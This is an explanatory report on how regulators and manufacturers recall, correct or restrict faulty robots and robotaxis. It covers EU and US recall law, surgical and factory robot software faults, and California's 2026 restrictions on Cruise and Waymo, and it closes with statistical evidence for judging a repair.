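The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will soon be the main law for industrial robots. It still applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after the latest amendment. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity requirements to start in December 2027 instead, but the 29 May 2026 version of the regulation did not include that delay.

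A manufacturer that has reason to believe one of its machines does not comply with the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine endangers people, the manufacturer must also immediately inform the authorities in the countries where it sold the machine.

The regulation defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from its user, and a withdrawal as a measure to keep products in the supply chain from reaching customers. A software update for robots that stay in their factories is neither, so a manufacturer can repair a whole European fleet without announcing a recall. A search for recalls will therefore miss some serious faults.

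According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230*, national authorities get their enforcement powers from a separate market surveillance regulation, 2019/1020, which already covers machinery. An authority that finds a dangerous machine normally gives the company a deadline to correct it. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict sales or order a withdrawal or recall. It must order a withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove a serious risk. It also informs the other member states, which can act against the same machine.

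Consumer robots may come under different product rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion probably covers most robot vacuum cleaners. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, covers risks that more specific laws leave out. It also gives consumers a remedy after a safety recall, normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

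The European Commission provides a template for recall notices under this regulation. The notice must tell consumers to stop using the product immediately unless they can safely keep using it for a time. The template includes a software update as one possible action, so a consumer recall need not involve returning the product. The Commission also tells companies not to mention that nobody has reported an accident, since this could make readers less likely to act.

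#### The AI Act's duty to correct

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

This duty will probably not apply directly to AI in industrial robots. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved machinery out of the Act's direct technical requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Act's rules for high-risk AI inside other products begin on the same date, according to the Council of the EU.

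The change was meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. It should matter little for recalls, because the Machinery Regulation imposes its own duty to correct a dangerous machine, whether the fault is in a neural network or a brake.

### When new software makes the owner a manufacturer

Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change can make the company that installs it legally responsible for the whole machine. This happens if the change is a *substantial modification*, which must meet all of these conditions:

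- someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk
- the machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough

According to Nemko Digital, a testing and certification company, anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a full conformity assessment and a new CE marking. The CE marking is a label declaring that a product complies with EU law.

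Suppose a factory writes its own program that lets an arm move twice as fast. The arm now takes longer to stop, so the light curtain is too close to it. If the factory has to add a laser scanner and reprogram the safety controller to use it, the change is a substantial modification. If the factory can move the existing curtain back instead, the change probably isn't a substantial modification, although the factory still has to protect its workers.

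A correction released by the manufacturer normally falls outside the definition because the manufacturer planned it. This is less clear for a robot cell, where the legal manufacturer is often an integrator, the firm that combined the arm with a gripper, conveyor and fences. The integrator may not have foreseen an update from the arm's maker. If the update changed the arm's movements enough that the cell needed new protective devices, the factory that installed the update could arguably become the cell's manufacturer, which would be perverse for a safety fix. Integrators can reduce the problem by listing in the cell's documentation which kinds of update they expect and what the factory must check afterwards.

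### Consumer robots in the United States

A company that sells consumer products must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. If the company is unsure, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate first. The CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund after a hearing, but it negotiates most recalls with the company.

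Recent recalls of household robots have mostly involved ordinary electrical faults. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660 pool cleaners in the United States and 2,530 in Canada, whose power adapters could overheat. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 pool cleaners recalled in April 2026 for overheating batteries. Both recalls offered a replacement.

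Robot mowers can also injure people with their blades. In Britain, Honda recalled its Miimo mowers in 2024 because repeated bumps could make the obstacle sensor stick, so that the mower could not detect that it had hit something. In its alert *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, OPSS, the British product-safety office, classed the risk as serious and said the mower breached machinery safety law. The listed serial numbers span about 16,500 mowers, but the alert does not give the number sold in Britain or returned.

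Software could partly correct a fault in two of Husqvarna's robotic mowers. The Automower 435X AWD and 535 AWD charged their batteries in a way that could wear them out early and start a fire, and several mowers had caught fire outside Australia before the Australian recall. In its *Electrical Safety Recall*, Husqvarna told Australian owners to install an update through a phone app and not to use or charge the mower until they had. Some mowers also needed a new battery. The US recall covered about 1,400 mowers, according to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022).

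An owner who had put the mower away for the winter could easily have missed the recall and plugged it in again in spring. According to Husqvarna's *Automower 435X AWD*, the mower warns its owner when the battery nears the end of its life and eventually stops working if the owner ignores the warnings. This safeguard protects only owners whose mowers already have the warning software.

Resale creates a similar problem. US law prohibits reselling a recalled consumer product, as the CPSC (2008) pointed out when it announced a recall of LawnBott mowers whose blades kept turning after someone lifted them. But a private seller may not know about the recall, and the buyer is unlikely to be on the manufacturer's mailing list.

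### Surgical robots

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the harm the product could cause. Class I means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. Class II means temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means that harm is unlikely. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report the action within ten working days. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to kill or seriously harm someone, but it rarely needs to because companies usually act first.

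#### The da Vinci test that gave no result

In 2022 Intuitive Surgical began a campaign to deal with failing screws in the instrument arms of its da Vinci surgical robots. The company introduced a test to find bent or misaligned screws, which could later break. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), a software error kept the test from showing technicians whether an arm had passed or failed. Arms that failed therefore stayed in use on patients.

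In November 2025 Intuitive told hospitals by email to stop using the affected systems immediately and wait for a technician. The recall covers 219 arms in the United States and 16 other countries and territories, and some robots have four recalled arms. The FDA classified the recall as Class II and still listed it as open, without giving the number of arms Intuitive had corrected.

This recall happened because the inspection step in an earlier repair campaign was faulty. Technicians had carried out the test, so counting completed inspections would not have revealed the problem. Intuitive could have found it by running the test on an arm known to have a bent screw and checking that the technician received a clear failure message.

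#### Unintended arm movements

The VELYS robot, made by Johnson & Johnson's orthopaedic business DePuy Synthes, helps surgeons prepare bone for an implant. In July 2026 the company recalled 29 robot stations because a software fault might make the arm move unexpectedly during bone preparation. It telephoned hospitals on 23 July and began sending sales staff with written notices the next day, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Velys Enabling Tech RoboticAssist Station* (2026). Hospitals had to quarantine the robot but could keep using its separate camera and navigation stations. According to the FDA's record, the cause was still under investigation.

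The company could contact every hospital directly because there were only 29 stations and it knew their serial numbers. A pool-cleaner manufacturer with more than 32,000 customers has to rely largely on public notices.

A restart can also be dangerous if the software loses a setting. Auris Health's MONARCH robot guides a camera into the lungs, and staff first select which side of the patient it stands on. If the program restarted before they loaded the instrument, it went back to the left-hand setting even if they had chosen the right. The arms could then touch the patient or the breathing tube, according to an FDA record of a January 2026 correction. The robot would be safer if it did not move after a restart until someone confirmed the side.

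### Factory robots in the United States

No US agency appears to have a general power to make a manufacturer recall a dangerous factory robot. The CPSC covers consumer products. The FDA can require manufacturers to correct radiation defects in laser products. That power might cover a robot's laser scanner but not an arm that fails to stop.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no specific standard for robots, but its inspectors can apply general rules on machine guards and on isolating power during maintenance, according to the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*. They can also cite an employer under the General Duty Clause, which requires workplaces to be free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. An OSHA presentation on such citations includes a case in which a robot completed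 an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

These powers apply to one workplace at a time. If 300 factories have arms with the same faulty software, a citation against one factory doesn't protect workers in the other 299. In an emergency, OSHA can ask a court to stop a dangerous practice, but only at that employer's site.

A safety notice from the manufacturer makes enforcement easier, because an employer who has received it can hardly claim not to have known about the hazard. But a manufacturer that issues no notice mainly risks lawsuits and lost customers. The European system is stronger here because an authority can act against the product itself.

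### Three notices from Universal Robots

Universal Robots, a Danish company, makes robot arms that can work near people. Between March 2025 and March 2026 it told customers about three software faults. It had found all three in its own tests and knew of no cases at customers' sites. The table gives the version numbers for PolyScope 5, the company's main control software. The first two faults also affected some versions of a newer system, PolyScope X.

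| Notice | Affected versions | Fault | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5.15.0 to 5.21.0 on UR20 and UR30 arms | Very harsh stops could damage a joint until it failed | 5.21.1 |
| October 2025 | 5.22 to 5.23 | The motors could keep their power after an emergency stop | 5.24 |
| March 2026 | 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 | The arm could accept remote commands while a person was controlling it up close | 5.25.1 |

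The safety system triggered the harsh stops when it detected a possible internal fault, and the stops gradually damaged the arm. A failed joint could kill someone within reach, according to Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2025). The corrected software stops the arm less harshly and detects joints that are about to fail, which the company repairs for free.

The October fault would have been easy to miss in a routine check because the arm still stopped when someone pressed the emergency button. To find the fault, a tester had to measure the motor power after pressing the button. Universal Robots acknowledged in its *Product Notice* (2025) that leaving the motors powered broke the rules for a category 1 stop, but saw no risk of injury because the safety system would cut the power if the arm moved. The risk does seem low, but a worker reaching into the machine would have depended on that monitoring,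 when an emergency stop is meant to remove the power.

The March 2026 fault was dangerous only if a user had opened network ports that are closed by default, and an outside party then connected and moved the arm while someone was within reach. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) warns that this could kill a person. A factory with open ports therefore had much more reason to update quickly than one that had kept the default settings.

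An owner who followed the notices had to update a UR20 running version 5.21.0 twice in just over a year, to 5.21.1 and then to 5.25.1. The October notice required a third update if the owner had chosen to install 5.22 or 5.23 in between. Version 5.24 fixed the emergency stop but still had the remote-command fault. Rolling back from 5.23 to 5.21.0 would have brought back the joint damage.

None of the notices gives the number of affected robots or the share that customers have updated. Universal Robots asked customers to confirm receipt of the two March notices, but a customer can do that and leave the old software running. The company also disclaims liability if customers ignore the notices. In the EU, such a disclaimer cannot remove a manufacturer's product liability to an injured worker.

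### Why updates reach factories slowly

Many factory robots have no internet connection, partly to protect them from attackers, so a technician has to install each update at the robot's controller. The manufacturer often can't see which software version a robot is running. It may not know where the robot is either, because distributors sell many arms and factories resell them when a production line closes.

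Even a factory that receives the notice has reasons to wait. Stopping one robot can stop a whole line, and Universal Robots' *Software Updates* warns that an update can change how the robot moves or which limits apply to it. The integrator may have chosen the arm's speed limits and the light curtain's position based on how the arm moved before the update.

After an update, the factory should therefore check the safety configuration, which includes speed limits, forbidden zones and the connections to stop buttons. On some ABB robots, the controller blocks automatic operation until someone loads and locks this configuration. Many controllers also display a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings. If the code is the same before and after the update, the settings have not changed, but the new software may still apply them differently. Technicians also need to test every stop and measure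 the stopping time again.

Suppose the update takes one hour per robot and the checks take three. A factory with 60 robots would need 240 hours of work, which would take two technicians 15 eight-hour days. The factory could reasonably combine the October 2025 update with planned maintenance, but it would not be reasonable to keep using an arm with open network ports for months while waiting for a convenient weekend. Closing the ports would reduce the risk in the meantime.

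The losses at each stage compound. If a notice reaches the current owners of 80% of the robots, the owners update 75% of those robots, and technicians properly recheck 90% of the updated ones, only 54% of the fleet (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9) has a verified repair.

### No known recall of a humanoid robot

No manufacturer or authority appears to have recalled a humanoid robot by early December 2026, although at least two have had accidents during tests. A Unitree H1 hanging from a crane in a laboratory thrashed about, brought the crane down and narrowly missed technicians, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. Neither accident shows that robots already sold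 had a common defect.

The weakness that let attackers take over nearby Unitree robots through Bluetooth was a stronger case for a recall, because it affected several models that customers already owned. Unitree promised software updates instead.

In July 2026, the United States banned humanoid robots made abroad, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). The ban differs from a recall because it is based on where a robot was made rather than on a defect or a broken safety rule.

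The absence of recalls is weak evidence that humanoids are safe. Until recently few humanoids existed, and they were mostly in laboratories and workplaces, where the owner can put up a barrier and a US manufacturer has no general duty to announce a recall. Their numbers are now rising quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

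Some are also intended for homes. Ngo (2025) reported in *China’s Unitree, behind world’s first kip-up humanoid robot, delays household models* that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expected in March 2025 that household models were more than two or three years away because of safety concerns. But by July 2026, Unitree's Chinese competitor UBTECH had more than 13,000 orders for a new series aimed partly at consumers, according to eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (2026).

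If a humanoid robot sold to American households had a dangerous defect, the CPSC could order a recall. Its power over identical ones bought by factories would be less clear, so those might be repaired only if the manufacturer chose to include them.

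## Restricting a fleet and deciding when it may return

A robotaxi company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, and the state can narrow, suspend or revoke it. So once California has restricted a permit, the company has to show that its cars are fit to return. In a recall, by contrast, NHTSA has to show that the vehicles have a safety defect if the manufacturer contests it. A US factory does not need a permit to switch on a robot, so an inspector who wants it stopped has to find something wrong with the workplace.

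A permit condition can also take effect sooner than a recall and can be more narrowly targeted. A recall covers every vehicle with the defect but does not by itself take any of them off the road. A permit condition can keep a fleet off one type of road, or off all roads at certain hours, while the rest of the service continues. It can also address problems that are not vehicle defects, such as a shortage of remote staff. Its main weakness is that it applies only in the state that issued the permit.

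The permit also covers cars a manufacturer has sold. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a manufacturer must tell buyers that they may use an autonomous vehicle only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. If the DMV suspended that permit, every customer in the state would lose the self-driving function at once, even those who had installed every update.

### California's graduated restrictions

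Until April 2026, the main formal sanctions in California's deployment rules were suspension and revocation. The older rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.20*, listed grounds ranging from lapsed insurance and misleading applications to failing to report changed information within 10 days. Stopping hundreds of cars over late paperwork would be disproportionate, so the threat of suspension was not very credible for minor violations.

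According to LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, an amended version of the 2024 bill would have let the DMV take "incremental enforcement measures" when a violation did not call for full suspension or revocation of a testing permit. The April 2026 rules now provide intermediate steps. The last column of the table gives an example of a problem each step could suit.

| Step | Effect | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
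| Fewer vehicles | Fewer cars can fail or block streets at once | Remote staff cannot keep up with requests |
| Smaller area or fewer road types | Cars avoid the conditions that trigger the fault | Cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| Shorter hours | The same, at particular times | Cars pass stopped school buses |
| A human on board | Someone can take over | Nobody has explained a fault |
| Suspension | Driving under the permit stops until the DMV reinstates it | The company has misled the DMV about a serious risk |
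| Revocation | The permit ends | The company cannot or will not correct the problem |

According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the DMV can also send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" before restricting its fleet, requiring it to provide information about traffic violations, risky driving or operation without the right permit.

To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data to the California DMV on how it has dealt with the deficiency, and the DMV decides whether that is enough. To expand what its permit allows, a company must submit an updated safety case and, for most vehicles, complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles across the intended operational design domain (the conditions the vehicles are designed for). The DMV has not announced a comparable mileage for lifting a restriction.

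### The Pony.ai and Cruise suspensions

The DMV suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing on 19 November 2021, three weeks after one of the company's cars hit a street sign in Fremont. Pony.ai kept a separate permit for tests with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect required it to put a human back in its test cars, although a driver could hardly have prevented the Fremont crash.

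In May 2022 the DMV revoked the second permit as well, because Pony.ai had failed to monitor the driving records of its safety drivers. The department found the problem while reviewing the company's renewal application. A recall could not have fixed this, because nothing was wrong with the cars.

The DMV improvised a step short of suspension with Cruise. On 17 August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, a week after the CPUC had voted to let the company expand its paid service. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV could get this agreement quickly because it had the power to suspend Cruise's permits.

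Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents, but each remaining car is as likely to make a mistake as before. Reducing the fleet suits problems that grow with the number of cars, such as blocked streets. Halving Cruise's fleet did not change how its cars responded after a collision, and on 2 October one of them dragged a pedestrian.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, 22 days after that crash. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to review its conduct, reported that staff had meant to play the full video for regulators, but internet problems had interrupted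 some showings and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

By either account, the DMV did not understand what had happened until well after it could have acted. A regulator that relies on a company's own recordings can restrict a fleet quickly only if the company is candid.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other city. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

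### China's permit freeze and Britain's authorizations

After Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, Bloomberg News reported in April 2026 that China had frozen new permits for autonomous vehicles. Such a freeze limits growth but leaves existing fleets on the road. It also affects companies whose cars have not failed. Including those companies can be reasonable for a few weeks, while nobody knows whether their fleets share the weakness, but it becomes harder to justify once investigators know the cause.

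It is unclear whether the freeze has ended. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, but that may not have required a new permit. Pony.ai plans to expand its fleet by the end of the year, which suggests it expects to be able to add cars. But some of those cars may go to other countries or operate under permits it already holds.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines permission and enforcement in one national system. The government may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government can attach conditions to the authorization and change them later, which allows gradual steps like California's. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorization, fine a company, or order the company to correct a problem.

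A company that runs vehicles with nobody responsible on board will need an operator's licence as well, so the government will be able to act against either the company that developed the driving system or the one that runs the fleet. This would suit arrangements like Pony.ai's, in which partners own the cars. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers on a large fleet.

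### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo introduced freeway driving slowly. In January 2024 it announced driverless trips on Phoenix freeways for its own employees (Waymo, *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). In November 2025 it began offering freeway rides to a growing number of members of the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). By autumn 2026 its cars could also use freeways in Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

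The next table follows the case from the first incidents that Waymo described in its recall report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving for the first time |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area enter freeway lanes under construction |
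| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving resumes |
| 29 June | The last car has the update |
| 29 July | Freeway rides for the public resume, first in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo's cars enter closed freeway lanes in eleven more incidents |
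| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

#### Two restrictions and a recall

Waymo lifted its first restriction after operational changes meant to improve how its cars recognized and responded to freeway closures. Those changes followed incidents in which cars had missed signs at a ramp. In May, cars instead entered a closed lane from the open lane beside it by driving between the cones. According to Waymo, the driving system had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

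*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces an online post in which a passenger said a Waymo car had driven through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from police. Waymo was much less specific when it confirmed the pause in freeway service that week, attributing it to "recent technical learnings" that it wanted to build into its software, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

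The recall, number 26E035, came three weeks after Waymo took the cars off freeways. The company reported it on 12 June, four days after the Safety Board's decision. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged the recall on 17 June and described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo later said the first cars had received it on 16 June.

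The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them the right priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added operational measures to keep cars out of planned closures and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

#### The return to freeways

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before every car had the update. It did not tell the regulator in its recall report whether only updated cars returned to freeways during those four days, though one sentence would have been enough. Waymo had good reason to send updated cars first, and it knew which software each car was running. If it updated the fleet at a steady pace, about two-thirds of the cars had the update when freeway driving resumed.

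The June return apparently did not include ordinary passengers. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public rides resumed on 29 July in Phoenix, and only for people Waymo had approved from an interest list. The Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days. Waymo said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* that the cars would also drive in areas with construction.

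Waymo took these steps in a sensible order. It updated the software, probably drove without public riders for a month, and then let riders back one city at a time, but the incursions began again.

#### The state restriction of 11 November

The DMV acted after two incidents in early November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates this to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the following week, which fits better with the three incidents Waymo listed for 9 November. In the second, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

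The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits in California, one for deployment and one for testing. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV found driverless freeway driving to be an imminent hazard because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars may still use surface streets and that Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV thus combined two of its steps, limiting the type of road and requiring a human on board for freeway tests.

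The DMV took at most six days to act once it knew of the Burlingame closure. In May and June, 21 days passed between the Bay Area incidents and the recall decision. An operator can be faster than either procedure. Waymo restricted its cars on 19 May, a day after the incidents. It was slower in the autumn, when its cars were still on freeways on 9 November after eight incidents in less than six weeks.

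The public learned of the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. By then Waymo had also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The company's own decision protected people in those cities, and Waymo could reverse it without asking the DMV.

#### Whether the restriction makes people safer

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101. Potter also cites the company's claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If those figures held on freeways, the restriction could cause some injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers.

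This objection relies on overall crash figures, which are weak evidence about construction zones. Waymo has carried the public on freeways only since November 2025, with long interruptions, so most of the miles behind its claims probably come from other roads. A fleet can also have an excellent average record and still be dangerous to one group, here the road workers behind the cones, who depend on drivers staying out of the closed lane.

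#### The position in December

Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. It has not set a date. Waymo did not yet have a final repair when it filed its November recall over closed freeway lanes. As of early December 2026, neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a return.

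### What would show that a repair works

Waymo could drive on freeways for some time and report that no car had entered a closure. How much this would prove depends on how far the cars had driven. The formula for staged rollouts also gives a limit on r, the average number of incursions per mile. After n miles without one, with 95% confidence,

r < 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, if an event never occurs in *n* miles, its rate is probably below 3/*n* per mile. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50 freeway miles a day, for a total of 3 million miles in 60 days. If none enters a closure, the rate of such entries is probably below 3 / 3,000,000, or one per million miles. At 50,000 miles a day, the fleet could still enter a closure once every 20 days.

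California asks for 25,000 test miles when a company wants to expand its permit, which is a far weaker test. By the rule, driving that distance without an incursion shows only that the rate is below one per 8,300 miles, so the same fleet could still have six incursions a day.

#### Why closures are a better measure than miles

The rule assumes that incursions are independent, but the recorded ones cluster. Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Seven entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area on 18 May, and five of the April incidents in Phoenix happened on one day. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so ten cars that pass one closure correctly provide little more evidence than one car would.

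Miles on an open freeway also reveal nothing about how a car behaves at a closure. It is better to count the different closures that the cars have met. If the cars in the example met one new closure a night, they have passed 60 in 60 days. The rule of three then gives

share of closures entered < 3/60 = 5%

This is much less reassuring than one incursion per million miles, although both figures cover the same 60 days. If the service then expands and the cars meet 60 closures a week, the evidence would be consistent with up to three bad closures a week, and several cars might enter each one.

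The difference matters in Waymo's case because its June remedy combined software meant to handle closures better with operational changes meant to keep cars away from planned ones. Engadget reported in July that Waymo might reroute cars "for reasons known ahead of time". Avoiding closures protects workers, but a clean record achieved this way is little evidence of how a car will handle a closure that is not on its map.

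Waymo's summer record may illustrate the problem. The autumn incidents it listed began no earlier than 1 October, 98 days after its return to freeways. If there were none in those 98 days, the rule of three would put the rate below one every 33 days, assuming steady driving. That rate would mean at most about 1.2 incidents over the next 40 days, but 11 occurred.

Several things could explain the gap. Freeway driving must have grown after public rides resumed, though only an increase to nine times its summer average would explain the whole gap. Three of the eleven incidents were probably at a single closure. The cars may also have met more closures or different kinds of closure, or a later software release may have changed their behaviour. Waymo could use its logs to distinguish between these explanations, and the DMV should ask for that analysis before it looks at any new mileage.

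To show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 300 different closures without entering any. To show fewer than 0.1%, it would need 3,000. Ideally it would count each type of closure separately, since a car that responds correctly to a closed ramp may still drive between cones from the next lane. It would also need to count police traffic breaks separately.

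#### Tests before the cars return

Different kinds of tests can each provide part of the evidence, so Waymo does not have to wait for its cars to come across 300 closures by chance. It should not use driverless cars to find out whether the first few closures go well.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded incidents | Whether the new software avoids the known mistakes | Closures unlike the recorded ones |
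| Simulated variations | Responses to many arrangements of cones, signs and traffic | Situations that the engineers did not think of |
| Closed course | How real sensors and brakes perform at a mock closure | Most of the variety on real roads |
| Freeways with a specialist on board | Behaviour at real closures, with someone ready to take over | Rare arrangements |
| Driverless return in phases | How the complete service works, including remote staff | Rare faults, until one causes an incident |

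Engineers should run the old software through the same simulations as the new version. If the old software also passes, the simulations do not reproduce the fault, so passing them does not show that the new version fixes it. Engineers should also set some recorded closures aside while they develop the repair and use them only for the final tests, because software can improve on the examples used to develop it without improving on others.

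In the May incidents, the cars sometimes entered a closure because they were avoiding another hazard, so a test with only cones and an empty road could miss the error. The simulation should include a competing hazard, such as a truck drifting towards the car from the other side.

Specialists can then take the cars to real closures. If road crews in a region set up 30 closures a night, a few test cars could pass 300 in ten nights. Reaching 300 different closures would take longer, since crews often work at the same place for several nights. Waymo already simulates what a car would have done if nobody had taken over, and it should count a simulated entry into a closure as a failure.

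A phased return should begin with updated cars only, without passengers and with a remote assistant alerted at every closure. The DMV could open freeways by day first, because crews do much of their work at night. Each phase would last until the cars had encountered a set number of closures. One entry into an active work zone would send the fleet back to the previous phase. Waymo followed part of this plan in the summer, bringing riders back city by city, but it has not published how many closures its cars encountered before each step.

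The DMV will have to judge evidence that Waymo selects and largely produces. Its rules let it consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, and it would make sense to do so here too. The experts could choose the simulated closures and keep them from Waymo until the software was final. Road authorities could also check the number of closures that Waymo reports against their own records of where crews had closed lanes.
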